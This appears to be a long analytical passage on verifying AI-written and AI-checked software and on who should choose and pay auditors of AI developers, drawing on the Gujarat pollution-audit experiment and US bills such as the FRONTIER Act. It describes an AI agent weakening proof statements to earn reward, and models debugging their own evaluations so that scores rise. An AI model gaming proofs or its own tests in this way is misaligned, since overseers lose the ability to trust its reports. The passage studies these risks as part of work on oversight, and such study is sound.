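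The proofs cover only part of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reported that DeepMind examined a test program for one-to-one messaging built from Signal's code. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) listed other parts left out, including group chats, the Android and iOS apps, and key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though every theorem was true. The proofs also exclude side-channel attacks, in which someone works out a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

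### Claude on Anthropic's own code

Anthropic also uses Claude to check its own software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Cherny had the model Opus 5.5 write formal descriptions of Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed bug fixes, some for timing faults between parts of the program that run at the same time.

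Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so has a commercial reason to stress that experts are still needed. They nevertheless call the bugs real and the result good news. A developer can confirm a reported bug by reproducing it, so it hardly matters whether the AI that found it also wrote the code. It matters much more when the AI reports that no bugs are left, because the developer can't confirm that in the same way.

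A formal description written by an AI may not describe the actual code. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, implements Raft, a published method for keeping such copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across the leading models in that benchmark, the descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only around 46% for agreement with the real code.

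Proofs about such a description can be valid and still show nothing about the product. The projects on the 123 libraries and on Signal avoided this problem by working from the compiled programs. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model mechanically, because an engineer who fixes a mistake in a translation rule corrects it everywhere at once. They also suggest running the model and the program on the same inputs, much as Anthropic did with its Python interpreter.

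The statement to be proved can also be wrong. Suppose a student writes that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This is false, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ, or 45. Researchers gave this step to an AI model that translates mathematics into Lean, and the model wrote a statement in which *x* had to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean would accept a proof of it even though the student's step is wrong.

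In Lean Squad, which the computer scientist Don Syme introduced in April 2026, AI agents also write the specifications, and other agents critique them. A critic could well notice an impossible condition like the one above, since that requires only logic. It is less likely to notice a misreading that it shares with the agent that wrote the specification, and experiments on AI reviewers suggest that sessions of the same model share many misreadings. Such a project needs at least one check independent of its own agents, such as an older program or a person who knows what the software is for.

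### Why nobody has to trust the author of a proof

Someone who receives a formal proof can run the checker on their own computer without the developer's permission, whereas the FAA could not rerun the judgements of Boeing's authorized representatives.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper. He wrote that he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he wrote, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Specialists can examine the checker closely, and the same checker works for millions of different proofs.

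A formal proof protects against both a dependent reviewer and correlated errors on the question of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A manager can't pressure a proof checker as they might an engineer. Even if a hundred agents share a misunderstanding about logic, their agreement doesn't count as a step in the proof. No arrangement in the aviation cases provided both protections.

The argument is sound, and anyone who cites the 737 MAX against AI verification should accept it. But it applies only to checking that a proof follows from its assumptions. A valid proof for Ariane 501 could have relied on Ariane 4's trajectory, and checking a proof would not have tested the assumption behind the 787 battery.

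### What an outsider still has to check

A developer's interests can still affect verification through the specification. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving instead of finding the bug. People have a similar incentive when they choose what to announce. A company could truthfully report fifty proved properties and leave out the one that mattered most to its customers.

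The model of the environment also needs examining. The Ethereum Foundation has listed what readers must trust in a set of Lean proofs about SP1, software that produces evidence that a program has run correctly. The list covers the formal description of the RISC-V processor, the tools that convert that description and SP1's own rules into Lean, any later processing, and the statements and axioms themselves. The processor description comes from a separate body, the Golden Model Task Group, which maintains it. A description with an independent author is less exposed to the proof writer's errors.

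Stated limits only help if somebody enforces them. Suppose an email program uses one of the 123 libraries to open attachments. The proof covers only inputs below 64 MB, so the email program would have to reject larger files, which the proof doesn't guarantee. Programmers who adopt the library years later may not know about the limit, just as the Ariane 5 partners inherited a limit that was not explained in the code.

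Axioms are statements that a proof uses without proving them. A proof that uses a false axiom can establish anything, as the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a proof of the theorem, only a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept.

Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition or by running compiled code, which is faster. The trick relied on a case where the two methods gave different results. Trail of Bits asked for one byte of text at an impossibly distant position. The definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

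The kernel, the small core of Lean that checks each step, was not at fault. To use the compiled code's result, the proof had to add an axiom stating that the result was correct. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem showed this axiom alongside the standard three. Anthropic's proof of the theorem uses only the standard three, so this fault does not affect it. Lean's developers merged a first repair within about three hours of the report and finished the rest in five days.

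Ilunga's example suggests that outsiders who know what to look for can detect a false proof, but a buyer who saw only Lean's tick marks would have believed it. Ilunga recommends following Lean's guidance for validating proofs from elsewhere and calls for more work on alternative kernels, since two kernels written by different people are less likely to have the same fault.

The compiler is also part of the toolchain, and a faulty one can turn correct source code into a faulty program. Proofs about the compiled program avoid this problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of this kind that experts and AI models produced together for x86, the processor family in most personal computers. Such work could eventually remove one of the limits of the RISC-V proofs.

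Outsiders can check axioms and tools more easily than specifications and environments. A command can list the axioms and a second checker can repeat the check, but judging specifications and environments takes knowledge of the product and the people who will use it. Keles, who strongly supports formal verification, says that hearing a system is "formally verified" does not fill him with confidence, because people mean many different things by the phrase. A developer who publishes the proof but not the specification gives outsiders very little basis for judging that claim.

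### Review without proofs

AI models also check a great deal of software without proving it correct. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads code, infers general properties it should have, and tests them on many generated inputs. For example, sorting a list a second time should change nothing. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. The researchers validated the bugs extensively by hand before reporting them, which guards against false alarms but does not reveal bugs the agent missed because it inferred the wrong property.

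When Claude looks for security flaws in open-source software, independent security firms review its findings before Anthropic reports them to a project's maintainers. These reviewers are more independent of the AI's developer than most, but there are too few of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by 22 May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, about 8%, and confirmed 1,726.

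About nine in ten of the reviewed findings were real. This high rate may not hold for the other 21,119 findings, because the firms give priority to the most serious flaws. It also measures only false alarms. Somebody would have to search the same code by other means to learn how many flaws Claude missed.

By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). AI can report flaws faster than people can confirm or fix them, and a company with such a backlog will be tempted to let AI confirm them too.

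Outsiders can see less of the verification done inside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic, to its credit, published a postmortem on changes that had passed several layers of review but made its product worse. As with CrowdStrike's tests, the number of layers matters less than whether any of them covers something the others do not.

### Models that debug their own tests

AI developers also use models to build and repair the tests that measure those same models. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and risks, that the model had helped debug its own evaluations. Such evaluations help developers decide whether a model is safe to release, so an error in them could matter more than an error in an ordinary program.

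Honest debugging can distort a model's score, as can a model that deliberately makes its tests easier. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and the grading program passes the model on 160, a score of 80%. The grader rejected 12 correct answers and accepted 12 wrong ones, so the errors cancel out and the score is right. The developer asks the model to find out why it failed 40 tasks. The model correctly attributes 12 of those failures to the grader, and the developer corrects those results. Nobody checks the passes, so the 12 wrong answers still count as correct. The score rises to 172 out of 200, or 86%, although the model is no better than before.

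The same habit could make a model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, which at least errs on the side of caution, but it would make the model look safer than it is on a test of good behaviour. Reviewers could find the problem by checking a random sample of passes as well as failures, if they had the full transcripts and the history of changes to the grader. A system card that discloses only that the model helped with debugging gives outsiders a reason to ask for those records but does not supply them.

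## Who chooses and pays the verifier: a field experiment and current proposals

Many of Boeing's reviewers said in a survey that they felt pressure, but their answers can't show whether it changed what they reported. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) came closer to answering that question with an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants, then compared the auditors' pollution readings with independent ones.

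### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Because its inspections had a poor reputation, the state's High Court in 1996 required yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

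The plant chose the audit firm and paid it, so the court's scheme included safeguards. Audit teams had to have qualified members and be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, and plants outside the reform later reported paying 24,000 on average. Taking the required readings at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At these prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry sued to end the audits because the board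 did not follow up on them, but it lost the case.

### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected about half for a reformed system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the usual one. They made four changes for the selected plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
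- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

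The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Suppose the legal limit for a pollutant is 150 units, the auditor reports 145 and the college finds 210. One difference proves little, because the plant may have changed what it was making. But chance is unlikely to explain why an auditor's readings are consistently lower than the colleges'.

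Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants audited under the usual system. The auditors there did not expect anyone to repeat their readings, and the results did not affect their pay.

### Effects on reports and pollution

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, and Duflo and colleagues thought these would attract less attention than much lower ones. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6% of audits.

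Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen or paid them. The reform therefore did not work simply by replacing dishonest or unskilled firms with better ones.

About six months after the last audits, a survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform, and that the dirtiest plants had improved the most. The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. The board could order a plant's electricity cut off, and it used its powers often. The researchers matched 8,627 inspections with 4,269 later warnings or penalties.

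The evidence has some gaps. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the reform did not change that. The comparison sample under the usual system over-represented plants whose auditors also worked under the reform, so the 29% may not hold exactly for the whole region. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around new rules. But random assignment makes this much stronger evidence about incentives than any accident report or employee survey.

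### Why nobody can credit a single change

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old fee could not afford to take the measurements. Without repeat checks, a better-paid auditor could keep the money and copy last year's figures, or accept a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat checks would have to outweigh the business that auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. The flat fee also protected the plants, because an assigned auditor could not demand more money for a good report.

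These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. A law that adopts only one of the changes might not achieve the 80% reduction. Opponents of developer-paid verification also can't use the result to prove that the source of payment mattered more than the repeat checks.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

Observational studies of other markets have found similar results. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. Garages seem to be more lenient when drivers who want a pass can go elsewhere. The areas could differ in ways the researchers did not measure, but the loss of failed customers is a credible reason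 for the leniency.

Credit rating is closer to AI verification because the work takes expert judgement and the clients are large. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

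Competition normally rewards whoever serves the customer best. When the customer wants a favourable report, it can reward leniency.

### What carries over to software

An AI developer can shop for a favourable review without changing verifiers, by running its AI reviewer again. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a certain fault each time, and its misses are independent. Over five runs, there is a 67% chance that at least one misses the fault, and the developer can keep the most favourable report. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who thinks the first report was a false alarm may adjust the instructions and try again. Recording every run in a log that the developer can't delete entries from would solve much of this problem.

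Verifiers also depend more on each client when they have fewer of them. An audit team in Gujarat with 15 plants could lose one and keep most of its income, but a verifier with two large AI developers as clients would lose half its income if one left. AI verifiers could therefore be more dependent on their clients than the Gujarat auditors were, even if they are more scrupulous.

Repeat checks transfer well to work that has a definite answer. An outsider can rerun a test, reproduce a bug or check a proof, just as a college could measure the same chimney. They are less useful for judging a specification. With a formal proof, who pays the verifier also matters most when judging the specification, because money can't change the proof checker's result.

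The experiment is relevant to dependent reviewers because its auditors had reason to misreport. It is much less informative about correlated errors, because a pollution meter does not rely on the plant's assumptions. If the engineering colleges' meters had had the same fault as the auditors' meters, the two sets of readings would have agreed and the auditors would have earned the accuracy bonus. Similarly, if outsiders repeated an AI review with the developer's own model, they could make the same errors and wrongly confirm the result.

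The plants in Gujarat also expected the regulator to act on what it learned. Accurate reports about software will have less effect if nobody has the power or will to act on them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Several US proposals would have government-licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), check AI developers. The most detailed is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

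The bill would require developers to hire an IVO if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The IVO would assess whether the developer adequately manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The bill defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The assessment would not cover an ordinary bug that the developer's AI failed to notice unless the bug affected those risks.

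The developer would "retain" an IVO, and so would choose it. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. The IVO provisions don't specify who pays, though whoever hires a verifier normally pays it. They also don't stop a developer from replacing an IVO whose conclusions it dislikes. The bill leaves it to the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure.

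A separate part of the bill would also require developers above a lower threshold to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own published safety framework. This part is more explicit about money. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result, such as by offering a bonus for a clean report. The auditor could still hope to be hired again the next year, which was the incentive Gujarat's auditors had.

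The bill is much stronger on access and reporting than the arrangements at Boeing were during the MAX certification. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so managers could not filter it first. The report would have to describe any important limits on what the IVO could examine. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model.

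The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This is the closest the bill comes to Gujarat's repeat checks, but it doesn't require that a minimum share of assessments be repeated, that they be chosen at random, or that a different IVO repeat them. The Under Secretary could presumably add these requirements by regulation.

An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified failed to mitigate risks to an acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This gives the IVO a good reason to report problems. But it could lose its licence only if somebody found the failure, and that could take years, whereas Gujarat's auditors could expect a repeat visit within weeks.

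Victims would have little power to hold an IVO to account. Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity may help attract verifiers to a market where one lawsuit could ruin them, but it removes another reason for them to be strict.

### California and Connecticut

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California's SB 813 would have let developers earn protection from tort liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, by meeting a private organization's standards. The state attorney general would have accredited these organizations, but developers would typically have selected and paid them. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

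A developer seeking a liability shield has a strong reason to look for the verifier most likely to grant it. This could also harm outsiders more than an ordinary lenient audit would, because a mistaken certificate could leave an injured person without compensation.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) created a voluntary pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection could approve up to five IVOs, each with its own definition of acceptable risk and its own methods. The department could suspend or revoke its approval if, for example, an IVO's process was ineffective, the IVO lacked independence, or a model it had verified caused harm that exposed a serious weakness in its methods. The act did not specify who would pay the IVOs.

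Under that act, a developer could use its verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not against the attorney general or a state agency. Developers that had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction would lose this benefit. This protection is weaker than a liability shield because the court could still find against the developer.

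Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) repeals the original section and replaces it with a new pilot effective from 1 October 2027, so no results can exist before then. In its own analysis, the legislature calls the new pilot "substantially similar" to the original (Connecticut General Assembly (2026)). Fathom, a non-profit that wrote model legislation for IVOs, confirms that the scheme is voluntary.

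| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Who licenses it and can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The pollution board certifies and can decertify |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A common pool | The pollution board certifies and can decertify |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | Not specified for IVOs, but probably the developer | The Under Secretary licenses and can revoke |
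| California SB 813 (failed) | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | The attorney general accredits |
| Connecticut pilot (original text) | The developer, if it takes part | Not specified | The consumer protection department approves and can suspend or revoke |

All three AI proposals resemble Gujarat's usual system more than the reformed one in who chooses and pays the verifier. The usual system also had certification, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of removal, and auditors still filed false reports. The federal bill adds published summaries and a power to order repeat assessments, so it may well work better, though how much better would depend on how often the Under Secretary used that power.

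### The objection to hiring referees, and the insurance alternative

The main objection in the Institute for Law & AI essay is that developers would choose and pay the organizations that certify them, which gives those organizations a financial reason to accept low safety standards. The Gujarat results and the New York emissions tests support this concern.

Supporters of IVOs start from a different problem. They think legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules quickly become outdated. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of IVOs as "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision. Fathom argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods while the government holds them accountable for real-world outcomes.

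Verifiers might compete both to find faults faster and to be easier to satisfy, and the customer decides which matters more. If the developer is the customer, the licensing authority has to penalize leniency enough to outweigh its commercial appeal. If the authority instead assigned the work, and gave more of it to verifiers with a record of accuracy, they would compete to be accurate. None of the three proposals does this.

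The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Suppose an insurer charges $10 million a year to cover losses of up to $500 million. If the annual chance of a full loss is 1%, the insurer expects to pay out $5 million a year. If it overlooks a fault that raises the chance to 5%, the expected payout rises to $25 million and the policy loses money on average. A verifier that overlooked the same fault would still collect its fee.

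Insurance is less effective when losses are rare. Even if the chance of a loss is 5% a year, there is a 60% chance of no loss in ten years, so a careless insurer could profit for a long time and undercut careful ones. Some losses could also exceed what any insurer can pay. Insurance is more promising for frequent, moderate losses from faulty software, where insurers would soon have enough claims to compare developers. It also requires courts to hold developers liable, so a liability shield would weaken it.

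### Principles for auditing AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of private auditors with secure access to confidential information. Contributors include people from both Fathom and the Institute for Law & AI, although the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. It sets out eight design principles:

- Audits should cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.
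- They should examine the whole company, including AI that it uses only internally.
- Each audit should state how much assurance it provides.
- Auditors should have deep access to non-public information, with protection for trade secrets.
- Monitoring should continue as systems change.
- Auditors should be independent and expert.
- They should be able to choose their own methods and criteria.
- Reports should communicate the results clearly.

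The principle on monitoring addresses what went wrong on Ariane 501. Auditors would state the assumptions and conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer held. Under such a rule, the finding that a number could not overflow would have lapsed when the software moved to a faster rocket, provided someone had written down the assumption behind it.

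Looking at the whole company guards against judging a system by one of its parts. A review of only the MCAS software on the 737 MAX might have found that it worked as specified, but the danger came from combining MCAS with a single sensor and pilots who did not know about MCAS.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best of current practice, as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, where auditors would have more access and rely less on the company's own statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not consider the top two levels feasible yet, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the developer's honesty.

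To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. This is weaker than requiring a common pool, but it acknowledges the problem of dependence, which the bills leave largely to regulators.

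The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the US body that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act still let companies choose their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

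The paper proposes letting AI summarize or analyse information for the auditor when the information itself is too sensitive to share. If the developer's own model writes the summary, the auditor may again see only what the developer's system shows. Using a model from another developer, or checking a random sample of summaries against the original documents, would reduce that risk.

### The case for keeping delegation

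Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections appeared to be failing. The successful reform still used private auditors but took control of the arrangement away from the plants, so it is not an argument for having the government do all the checking.

The practical reasons for delegating are at least as strong in AI as in aviation. Developers have the computers, the records and the people who understand the models. Agencies would struggle to recruit enough experts, and the systems may change before a new inspector has learned how they work. Aviation also remained very safe while the FAA delegated most of its certification work. On the MAX, Boeing staff asked the right questions about MCAS, and an outside inspector with only a day for the review might never have thought of them.

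Random assignment has a drawback here that it did not have in Gujarat. An auditor can learn to sample another plant's wastewater fairly quickly, but a team may need months to understand a developer's systems, and assigning a new team every year would waste much of that effort. An authority could instead assign a verifier for a fixed term of several years and prevent the developer from ending the contract early. The verifier would have time to learn the systems, and would gain nothing by pleasing the developer if the authority also decided who got the next contract.

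Developers may object that they can't show their most valuable secrets to a stranger chosen by lottery. The concern is fair, but the FRONTIER Act already allows security rules for verifiers, and the authority could draw from a short list of organizations that had passed security checks. But a lottery among only two or three qualified organizations would offer little protection, so Brundage and colleagues treat rapid growth in the number of capable auditors as an urgent need.

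### What outside checks of a sample would cost

Independent auditing in Gujarat cost roughly 50,000 rupees ($1,000) per plant a year, about twice what plants had been paying. Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant under the reform. Duflo and colleagues put the travel and sampling for a full audit at about 26,000 rupees, so repeating a fifth of the visits adds about 5,000 if a repeat visit costs the same as an ordinary one. Much of the increase paid for measurements that the old price did not cover. The researchers raised the money for the experiment themselves, so a permanent scheme would need a levy on the plants or public funds.

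A similar check of software could take much less work than reviewing everything. Suppose a developer's AI approves 10,000 code changes a year, and an outside body selects 200 at random. If engineers need two hours for each, the work takes 400 hours, or about ten weeks for one person. If 1% of the approved changes are faulty and the engineers recognize every fault they see, the chance of finding at least one is 87%. If they recognize only half, it is 63%. The same 200 checks would give almost the same chances if the AI approved a million changes and the same share were faulty, so the sample does not have to grow with the amount of code.

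The outside body has to choose which changes to examine after the AI has approved them. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could have its AI or its best engineers spend more time on those changes. In Gujarat, both kinds of audit were scheduled in advance, which gave plants a chance to run cleaner that day. Only the colleges' repeat visits were unannounced.

A random sample can reveal a reviewer that is often wrong or dishonest, but it will probably miss a single disastrous mistake. If one change among the 10,000 could cause a serious accident, a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it. The developer or the authority would have to identify the most dangerous parts and have outsiders examine all of them. Boeing and the FAA did not classify MCAS as one of the most dangerous parts of the 737 MAX, so outsiders should also check a sample of the changes that the developer has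 labelled low-risk.
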